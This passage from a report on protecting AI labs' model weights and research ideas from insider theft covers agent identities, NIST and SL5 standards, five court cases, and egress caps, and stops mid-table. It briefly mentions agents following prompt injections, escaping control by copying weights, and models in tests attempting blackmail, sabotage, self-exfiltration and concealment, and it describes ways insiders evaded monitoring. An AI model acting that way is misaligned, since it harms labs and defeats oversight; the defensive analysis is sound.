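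The logs also become harder to interpret. Suppose the repository log shows that the engineer's account copied 3,000 files at 3:12 a.m. She may have been working late, or an agent may have been doing what she asked. The agent may have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection). Someone may have stolen her token, or she may be stealing the code herself and intend to blame the agent. SP 800-171 requires a log record to show who was involved. This record names her account, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is true. As agents make large downloads routine, a person's large download also looks less unusual.

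In November 2026 NIST published findings from a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the findings include a warning that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions by agents. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is now considering changes to its guidance on logs.

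#### Giving agents their own identities

A lab can resolve much of this confusion by giving every agent its own identity, linked to the person who started it. The agent's permissions should cover only files that the person may read and the task requires, and its credentials should expire when the task ends. The log would then record, for example, that an agent opened 12 files for a named engineer on a named task. If the same agent opened 3,000, an analyst could ask that engineer why the task needed them.

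The lab also needs a list of all its non-human identities. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at AWS, advises organisations to catalogue the roles programs run under, API keys, service accounts, trust relationships between services, and delegation tokens, which let one program act for another. The lab needs this list when someone leaves. Closing a departing engineer's account within a day meets the usual departure rule, but an agent she set up may have a separate key that still works.

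On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among them least privilege, single-use servers, and a monitored gateway that allows only approved connections. The agencies tell labs to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. They single out copying model weights and running a model where nobody monitors it as ways an agent could escape control.

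Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. It would therefore exclude an agent that copies the weights on an engineer's orders, or one that obeys a prompt injection. A lab that sends uninstructed actions to its AI safety team and employee theft to its security team should give both teams the same logs, because neither can know at the start of an investigation which kind of case it has.

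#### Agents as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models belong in insider risk programmes. Under the US government's definitions, an insider is someone who has authorised access and uses it in a way that causes harm, intentionally or not. Models increasingly have such access, and in tests some have tried to blackmail people, sabotage work, copy their own weights or conceal what they had done. Yet most insider programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel", so their checks and monitoring may not cover models.

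The memo is about government agencies and their contractors, but its point about coverage also applies to labs. The training, background checks and written policy on xAI's list of measures all apply to people. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that still work if a model evades both. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in a contrived test does not prove that a model will misbehave in use.

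The claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far for a lab's purposes. A lab can confine an agent to a sealed environment, record every command it gives and remove its access in the middle of a task. It could not control an employee so completely. But a lab may also run thousands of copies of one model, and a weakness in one copy is probably present in all of them.

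In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked permission frameworks for agents as the field's third most important need. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. Independent reviewers checked whether such interests had affected the paper's recommendations.

### Additions to the standards for AI

Several organisations are adapting general security standards to AI, and most of this work is unfinished. NIST is writing overlays, which take controls from SP 800-53 and add explanations and values for a particular kind of system. The project appears under two names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and COSAiS became COSIS.

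NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents, one for multiple agents working together, and one for AI developers. The developer overlay matters most to a lab. However, the project page, updated on 20 October, lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and one annotated outline from January 2026. That outline covers predictive AI, and in it NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. If the developer overlay makes the same assumption, it will start from a lower level than the Foundation for American Innovation recommends. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST had hoped to release the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

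NIST's second project applies its Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, was released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It covers protecting AI systems, defending against attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence, so weight theft is only a small part of it. NIST held three online working sessions on the profile in spring 2026. The project's page, now renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status in November as "Reviewing Comments". A lab that says it complies with either NIST project is therefore referring to a draft or an outline.

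The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is further along. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, along with materials for assessors, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). One domain is devoted to model security, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). The foundation's gap analysis came out four months before this version, so it could not have taken it into account.

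The matrix's separate guidance for model developers, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), calls for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, such as the deployment of a new model. If labs followed this rule, it would help cover clusters that open between SOC 2 examinations. However, the guidance leaves much to the company, including how it ranks its risks and how often it assesses each system.

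#### The SL5 standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most demanding of these documents. Its name refers to level five, the top of RAND's scale for protecting weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, wrote it. The project's official page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists AI lab decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers among the participants. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

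Version 0.1, dated March 2026, is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, chips with built-in security and a system for vetting staff. The task force wants labs to be able to reach level five by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. No lab could meet the standard today, because large parts of it do not exist yet.

Several of its controls would constrain an engineer with legitimate access. Two authorised people would have to approve critical operations on protected models. For operations on weights, at least one of them would need the highest of five internal clearance levels. Nobody could be alone in a room with access to the protected network. The lab would run an insider threat programme with closer monitoring for more sensitive jobs. A lab that had adopted only SP 800-171 would have to add the two-person rule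 and the insider threat programme.

The draft lists the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief at Anthropic among its contributors, with a note that this does not imply their endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They treat AI models that might copy themselves as a form of insider threat, but this version contains no measures specifically for such models.

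The greatest practical obstacle may be the limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave. Each enclave must stay in one building, and any transfer above the limit must be physically carried on encrypted drives. A lab that trains one model across several sites could not exchange updates over the network nearly as fast as it does now. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might instead synchronise once a day by sending drives to one another, but they call this speculative and accept that multi-site training may be infeasible under their rules.

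## Testing the controls against recorded insider cases

The SL5 draft is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The insider cases that have reached US courts are much simpler, and most involve one or two employees who began with ordinary access to their company's files. The three items on xAI's list can be compared with what people did, or allegedly did, in five recent cases.

All five cases are in federal court in northern California, but they differ in legal weight. xAI and Apple have each filed a civil complaint, which is one side's account. In two other cases, prosecutors have brought criminal charges, which require probable cause but not proof. In the fifth, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, and the judge later threw out half the counts.

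### The argument from authorisation

The argument against relying on the three controls is that they work mainly by determining who may open which files, and engineers who steal from their employer usually start with files they are allowed to open. The system correctly gives them a readable copy, because the request is no different from one made on a normal working day. The copying is theft because of where the file goes or why the engineer took it, and neither affects the access decision.

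If this is right, implementing the controls better would not help much. Even if a lab encrypted every laptop, removed every unneeded permission and passed every audit, its engineers could still copy the code they work on.

The argument depends on whether the copying began from authorised access, which may vary from case to case. It also requires that the controls do little except check authorisation. That is true of full-disk encryption, but SP 800-171 also restricts where information may travel, and SOC 2's criterion CC6.7 covers the movement of information. A lab that applied these parts strictly would have a control based on where the information is going.

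### Copying from a company laptop

xAI hired Xuechen Li in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, to develop and train Grok. The company alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage that he controlled, which could have been physical, online or both. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a statement that he had returned all of xAI's documents.

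xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to "detect and prevent data exfiltration". By then 17 days had passed since the copying, and Li had been gone for ten. A review within six days would have caught him while he was still an employee. The company also alleges that he deleted his browser history and system logs and disguised the files before uploading them. The security software's records evidently survived, but xAI does not explain why software meant to prevent exfiltration did not stop the upload.

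According to xAI, Li admitted taking the files and covering his tracks in a handwritten statement and in meetings on 14 and 15 August, with his lawyer present. It also says that he later withheld the password to the main account involved and that, when xAI objected, his lawyer said Li did not remember it. This is the company's account, not a court's findings.

Li's lawyer conceded at a hearing on 2 September 2025 that the judge would issue a restraining order, but objected that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the judge modified and granted the order the same day and allowed xAI to start collecting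 evidence early. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues and does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets. xAI's separate suit against OpenAI failed in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Li's case is the most direct test available because xAI says all three items on its list were in place. If its account is accurate, none of them stopped the copying. The logs that exposed it came from exfiltration-monitoring software, which is not on the list.

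#### Ding at Google

Ding's case has the most evidence behind it. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said that from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. A 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The material described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network component and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

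Google's data loss prevention (DLP) systems did not flag Ding's copying. According to the original indictment, as reported in TechSpot's *Former Google engineer indicted for allegedly stealing AI secrets*, he copied the contents of more than 500 files into a note-taking application on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs so that the DLP systems would not detect it. Prosecutors alleged that a technology company in China was paying him $14,800 a month at the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*.

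Google learned in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload in the indictment, that Ding had been uploading files. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that he told an internal investigator the files were evidence of his work and that he did not plan to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Prosecutors also said that he had downloaded the material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving.

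In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying, that it would benefit the Chinese government.

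On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

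In the August ruling, the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Either way, the uploads continued for almost a year and did not require a state's resources.

### When access ends, or seems to

The Li and Ding cases closely fit the argument from authorisation. Two other cases concern what people allegedly did after their employer had withdrawn their access, or believed it had.

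In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the engineer Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The charges are conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Both sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked for a company that makes phone processors. Prosecutors say the three used their jobs to obtain hundreds of confidential files, including material on processor security and cryptography, and that some of the material reached Iran. The secrets concern phone chips, not AI models, but the defendants' alleged methods of moving them would work as well for a design document at an AI lab.

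Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*, a Romanian account of CNBC's reporting, says that Google described three safeguards. It restricted access to sensitive information, required two-factor sign-in for work accounts and logged file transfers to outside platforms such as Telegram. Google said that routine security monitoring detected the alleged theft. In August 2023 it cut off Samaneh Ghandali's access. She then signed a sworn statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors say the statement was false.

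Prosecutors allege that the defendants later photographed computer screens to avoid digital monitoring, taking dozens of pictures the night before a trip to Iran, according to B1 TV's *Secrete comerciale de la Google furate de trei ingineri pentru Iran*. The data they allegedly opened in Iran included the architecture of Snapdragon phone processors. That material probably came from Khosravi's employer, and Google could not have protected it by closing an account. The charges do not establish that any of this happened.

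#### Apple's former engineer

Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer, left Apple in January 2026 for OpenAI's hardware division. Apple sued on 10 July, alleging that he kept his company laptop and found that an authentication bug still let him reach Apple's internal systems. While working at OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential engineering files on unreleased products, technical specifications and manufacturing processes, according to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit?* (2026). Like the Ghandali case, this one involves hardware, not AI models.

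Apple also alleges that Liu told a colleague about the access and that she helped him get more information through her laptop before she, too, joined OpenAI in April. OpenAI, answering for itself and not for Liu, said it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *'LOL, I found out I can access the network storage'*. Apple added allegations on 31 August, and *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reported its claim that a laptop proves a former employee used Apple's files for OpenAI.

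Liu's alleged downloads are an exception to the argument from authorisation, because his permission should have ended with his job. Both SOC 2 and SP 800-171 have rules about removing access when people leave. Proper removal would have stopped him, but an auditor might not have noticed the problem. If Apple's records correctly showed that it had closed his account while the bug still let his laptop in, comparing a list of leavers with account records would not reveal the problem. To find it, somebody would have to try to open the file store as a former employee.

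The colleague's alleged help brings the argument back. She still worked at Apple, and fixing the bug would not have affected her laptop.

### A recorder in a conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged in October 2026, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that on 28 September he plugged a recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one, which the FBI says filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. Authorities arrested him on 9 October, and the company dismissed him.

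The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge against Alfozan as using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge is narrower than some coverage suggests and does not include espionage or trade-secret theft. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said his personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations made throughout September, many discussing possible trade secrets. His phone had a photograph of a confidential partnership term sheet, and he seemed to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If the recorder was installed on 28 September, the earlier recordings were made by some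 other means or with the recorder in an earlier position. The routine check that found it, described in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, would then have come after weeks of recording.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported that prosecutors have pointed to his messages with a member of the Saudi royal family and to a one-way flight to Riyadh that he was due to take three days after his arrest. But in November they said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" at present. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027,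 though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

This case falls outside the argument from authorisation for a different reason than Liu's. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room. His permissions on OpenAI's computers made no difference, because the conversations never had to pass through those computers. A recorder can capture an algorithmic insight before anyone has written it down. Prosecutors say Alfozan himself used encryption to protect the recorder's memory card.

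### What each control would have done

The SOC 2 column below refers to controls that a company could have written to meet the criteria, because a SOC 2 report cannot block anything. "Would have logged" means only that a record would exist. The entries are judgements based on what the requirements cover and the facts alleged in each case.

| Case and legal position | In force for the systems involved? | SOC 2 controls | SP 800-171 | Full-disk encryption |
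|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, xAI (civil claim, restraining order in September 2025) | All three, according to xAI | Would have logged, if monitoring covered uploads | Would have blocked, if the lab allowed only approved destinations and storage devices | Irrelevant |
| Ding, Google (convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing) | Not known | Would have logged, if monitoring covered uploads | Would have blocked, if the rules told personal cloud accounts from company ones | Irrelevant |
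| Ghandali and others, files sent to an outside platform (indicted) | Not known | Would have logged | Would have blocked, if the platform was not approved | Irrelevant |
| Ghandali and others, photographs of screens (indicted) | Not known | Would have logged the opening of a file at most | Would have logged the opening of a file at most | Irrelevant |
| Liu, Apple (civil claim) | Not known | Would have blocked, if removal of access had worked | Would have blocked, if removal of access had worked | Irrelevant, since he could unlock the laptop |
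| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged with interception, pleaded not guilty) | Not known | Would have blocked entry, if the room was inside the boundary and locked | Would have blocked entry, if the room was inside the boundary and locked | Irrelevant |

Full-disk encryption is irrelevant in every row because none of these people needed to break into a locked device. The SP 800-171 column is more favourable, but every "would have blocked" depends on a condition, and in most cases the lab itself decides whether that condition holds.

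#### The reply from stricter settings

A supporter of SP 800-171 could answer that these conditions are achievable. A lab that gives each engineer only the access they need and blocks unapproved outgoing connections would be applying the standard as written. On this view, the cases show loose settings rather than a flaw in the controls.

Narrower access would have done little to stop Li. xAI describes him as responsible for components across its entire technology, so limiting him to what his tasks required would still have left him with access to nearly everything. It might have done more to stop Ding, whose files ranged from chip designs to networking hardware although his job was to write software. It is hard to judge from outside whether he needed all of them for that job, and Google's managers may have had good reasons for giving him access.

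Outbound blocking is the stronger part of the reply, but Ding's uploads show that the kind of blocking matters. DLP software that recognises sensitive content can fail when somebody changes the content's form. A rule based on destination would not have depended on the files' form. But Ding uploaded the files to Google's own cloud service, which Google could hardly block altogether, so the rule would have had to distinguish his personal account from the company's. An AI lab that also sells cloud storage would face the same difficulty.

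The Ghandali case shows a limit of blocking. If the charges are true, losing access and knowing about the monitoring did not stop the defendants, who turned to cameras. Having to use cameras probably still reduced the amount they could take. Google's logs concerned transfers of hundreds of files, while the defendants allegedly took dozens of photographs before the flight.

The smaller the asset, the less this reduction protects it. A photograph of a screen showing 50 lines of 80 characters captures about four kilobytes. Copying two terabytes of weights this way would take some 500 million photographs, or nearly 16 years at one a second. Copying a 10-kilobyte document describing a new training method would take three photographs. A lab that closes every electronic route out has therefore protected its weights well against an engineer with a phone, but it has hardly protected its most valuable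 ideas.

The argument from authorisation therefore fails as a general claim about SP 800-171, because the standard can restrict where data is sent as well as who can access it. The argument still holds against full-disk encryption. A lab's claim to have adopted SP 800-171 also doesn't show how strictly the lab applies it, since both loose and strict implementations are described as adoption.

Authorisation controls also made it easier to link transfers to a particular person, a use the table leaves out. When every account belongs to a named person who signs in with two factors, an employee cannot easily claim that a stranger made the transfers in the log. This helps an employer or prosecutor after the theft, but by then a competitor may already have the files.

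### Which thefts reach court

Five cases cannot show how often the controls fail, because court records include only thefts that somebody detected and chose to pursue. Suppose two labs each face 100 attempts at copying. The strict lab blocks 90 and detects half of the ten that succeed. The loose lab blocks none and detects five. If both labs sue over every theft they detect, each brings five cases, even though the strict lab has had five undetected thefts and the loose lab has had 95.

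Court records rarely include thefts that the controls prevented. An engineer who could not open a project's files, whose upload failed, or who decided against stealing after learning about the logs seldom becomes a defendant. Without these cases, the controls look less effective than they are. Court records also omit thefts that nobody detected, which makes monitoring look better than it is.

The photographs are the best evidence that undetected thefts matter. Google had flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity before the night the defendants allegedly photographed screens. Prosecutors reported the picture of OpenAI's term sheet after the recorder had made Alfozan a suspect. Photography did not raise the initial suspicion in either case. Someone who used only a camera, without uploading a file or planting a device, would probably not appear in these records.

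Companies and prosecutors also choose which detected cases to pursue. Each of the five cases involves a rival employer or foreign contacts, which makes it more serious and probably more likely to reach a court. Engineers who keep private copies of old code for reference may well be more common, and companies might settle those cases quietly. A company that sues also has a legal reason to describe its precautions generously, since US law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. xAI's statement that all three controls were in force comes from such a complaint.

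Selection bias in the recorded cases weakens any estimate of how often theft happens more than it weakens the argument that authorised access is enough for a theft. One well-established case is enough to show this, and Ding's trade-secret convictions provide it. If xAI's account of both the copying and the controls is accurate, Li's case also shows that such a theft can happen at a company with all three controls.

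None of the five cases includes a specific public allegation that someone took model weights. That may be because weights are large and few people can reach them, in which case the restrictions around them are working. A careful thief may also have taken weights without leaving a trace that a lab has found. Court records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

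## Limiting what one engineer can copy

If weights are missing from the court cases because few employees can access them, labs have good reason to restrict that access further and to set similar limits on code and ideas. Measures range from shorter access lists, which cost little, to sealed rooms that nobody may enter alone. Most protect weights much better than ideas.

### Five levels of protection for weights

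*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives labs and governments a common scale for these measures, with five security levels defined by the attacker each should withstand. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 ways of attacking weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Level one should stop amateurs, level two should stop most professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level three should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Levels four and five cover the intelligence services of leading states, but only level five aims to stop their highest-priority operations.

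Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures the researchers estimated to be the minimum after consulting the experts. RAND offered the benchmarks as a guide and said they were not a compliance standard.

RAND left insiders out of security level two but warned that they are one of the biggest risks at that level. At level three, it grouped them with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An engineer has much less money and equipment than a gang but already has access that the gang would have to steal.

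### Fewer people, fewer copies, shorter access

A lab's cheapest step is to reduce the number of people who can open the weights and the number of places that hold them. At RAND's level two, the lab keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and monitors copies across its network. Level three adds central management and dedicated machines. Many other controls depend on this step, since strict rules on the main store don't protect a copy that an evaluation team left in a shared folder.

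Teams lose some convenience because they can no longer keep their own copy near whichever chips are free. The measure also tends to fail gradually, as backups, experiments and partners' systems create new copies and people who change projects keep their access until someone reviews it.

Ideas, such as training methods, exist in even more copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest storing the sensitive parts of a training method separately and having software assemble them only when a job runs, then delete the assembled version or restrict access to it. A thief would find fewer complete copies, but the engineers who write and debug those parts would still read them.

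Expiring access limits how long each remaining person can reach the weights. An engineer requests access for a specific task, such as moving a model to new servers, and the system withdraws it automatically after, say, four hours. If 40 people have permanent access for 250 working days a year, there are 10,000 person-days on which a stolen account would give access to the weights. If each person needs access for only half a day a week over 50 weeks, expiry cuts the total to 1,000.

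That reduction mainly helps against outsiders with stolen accounts. An insider can request access for a genuine task and copy the file while doing it. The lab will probably also need emergency access for repairs, which a dishonest engineer can abuse unless someone reviews every use.

### Two-person authorisation

A two-person rule deals with insiders more directly, because one dishonest employee cannot act alone. SP 800-171 does not contain such a rule, although the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 did. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, recommends the rule, which it calls "quorum-based access", and notes that it also catches honest mistakes.

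In May 2025, Anthropic described a working system for limiting employees' access to model weights. An employee who needs access must sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. However, the security standard Anthropic was meeting did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders.

A lab can also build the approval rule into its encryption. For example, it can split the key that unlocks the weights into three shares, held by different people or systems, and require any two of them to use the key. An administrator who changes the approval software would still need a second share.

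Requiring a colleague to approve each request for the weights takes up staff time. If 50 people each need the weights twice a day and each request takes five minutes to read and approve, approvers spend more than eight hours a day on requests. Busy approvers may soon stop reading the reasons. Giving staff other ways to use the model reduces the number of requests, so approvers review the remaining ones more carefully.

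Requiring an approver protects less when the person making the request can choose who approves it. If one employee in 200 would help a thief, an approver chosen at random will almost always be honest, but a thief who can choose needs to find only one willing colleague. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adopts an SP 800-53 control that suggests rotating approval duty to reduce collusion.

Honest approvers are probably the greater weakness. An engineer can give a real work reason for access, and the approver doesn't see what happens afterwards. Approval is more useful if it covers the copying itself, because a request to send a two-terabyte file to an unfamiliar address is easier to judge than a request for four hours of access.

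### Using weights without reading them

Since few people need the weights file itself, RAND's level three lets staff use weights only through software that makes copying harder. A researcher sends a question or training examples to a service on the machine that holds the weights, and the service processes them and returns the result. It has no command for sending the file. RAND also wants the service's code to offer only simple operations and to rely on as little outside software as possible, because each extra feature could provide another way to reach the weights.

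Researchers who study a model's internal workings lose the most from this arrangement. If a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every word fragment it processes, recording all of them for a passage of 1,000 fragments produces 3.2 gigabytes. Sending that much data out for every experiment would be impractical, so Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside the protected area with the weights.

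The service's answers also reveal a little about the model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered embedding matrices, the tables that turn word fragments into numbers, from OpenAI models. Experts disagree widely about how much further such attacks could go. A more immediate weakness is that the engineers who maintain the service need deeper access than its users, so the two-person rule has to cover them.

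### A cap on what leaves the network

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way, whatever method they used. The limit works even if nobody recognises the thief, and it applies to engineers with full permission to read the weights.

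The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds (about 2.2 hours) at one gigabit per second and 800,000 seconds (about 9.3 days) under a cap of 10 megabits per second.

| What a thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | Under a cap of 10 megabits per second |
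|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | About 9 days |
| Weights of a model a hundredth of the size | 10 gigabytes | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Code archive | 50 megabytes | 0.4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Document describing a training method | 10 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a hundredth of a second |

With the cap, stealing the largest model takes more than a week instead of an afternoon, which gives the lab's monitoring a reasonable chance to catch the theft. The cap makes almost no difference to the theft of code or documents, and it gives little protection to small models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave.

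If legitimate traffic uses 90% of the cap, a thief can use only one megabit per second without slowing other people's work, and needs about 93 days to copy the weights. A thief who takes more risks complaints from the people affected. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how compressing the weights shortens such a theft, so a lab should set its cap based on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief.

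#### What the cap costs

A cap of ten megabits per second is enough for a lab's own staff but not for a popular chatbot. If a word fragment takes four bytes and each reader receives 50 a second, the cap supports about 6,000 readers at once. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution, since ordinary text compresses much better than weights. A lab that compresses its model's answers could lower the cap without serving fewer people. The paper also sketches a design in which the most capable model sends very short answers to a weaker model outside the cap, which writes the full text.

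Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out the model's answers without its written reasoning, and summaries of experiments instead of raw results. Researchers would then have less to look at when an experiment goes wrong.

Anthropic introduced egress controls in 2025 and called them preliminary. It said the work had required it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult.

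#### How the cap fails

The cap's most obvious weakness is its exceptions. A lab has to move weights between data centres and sometimes to cloud companies that resell its models, and each of these routes needs a higher limit. An engineer who can use one of them is not bound by the normal cap. The encrypted drives that the SL5 draft prescribes for large transfers also need guarding, because the cap does not apply to a drive that someone carries out by hand.

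A software cap also depends on trusting the administrators who can change it. RAND, at level four, and Thiergart and colleagues both call for hardware-enforced limits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining the cap with a rule that every message leaving a model's server must match an incoming request, identity checks on users, and quick removal of their access. An insider can send requests too, but each one would then leave a record under a user's name.

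### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Confidential computing is the usual name for encryption in use. It hides a running model's weights from the server's administrators, who may work for the cloud company that owns the machine.

Before the lab's key server releases the key, the chip must send a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running, a step called attestation. The manufacturer built the signing key into the chip, so another machine cannot easily imitate the chip. If the software is not on the lab's approved list, the server does not release its key.

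RAND includes confidential computing at level four "when available". In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues found that it was only partly available. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for some of the protection, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so labs that want them must persuade chip makers early.

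The main drawback for research is that only approved software can use the weights. An insider could still defeat the method by getting approval for a program that writes the weights out in readable form, because attestation would correctly confirm that the approved program is running. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that someone could combine several harmless-looking approved operations to extract data. One remedy is to approve only complete tasks that reviewers have checked as a whole, but this leaves researchers even less freedom to improvise.

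Confidential computing is therefore good protection against machine operators, but how well it protects against the people who write the code depends on how carefully someone else reviews that code.

### Why ideas need different protection

These measures rely on weights being large or on keeping them in a few places, but ideas are small and go wherever researchers go. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 of their 44 attack routes from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six: former employees, elicitation (drawing secrets out of someone in conversation), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

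The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people individually. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker and how well defences would work. The researchers combined these judgements into scores from one to five, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' scores to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

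Participants rated human routes as highly feasible for attackers of every class, including amateurs. Many such attacks need little technical skill because they exploit the lab's own lapses, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Former employees may not realise that something they know is secret. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers tried to obtain sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

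The ratings are opinions, and nobody has measured how often these routes succeed against AI labs. The panel also had more expertise in security than in AI research, which was a listed speciality for only one participant. Its judgement of the attacks therefore probably deserves more weight than its judgement of how much the defences would burden researchers.

The resulting scale has five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the matching security level for model weights.

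| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work, according to RAND |
|---|---|---|
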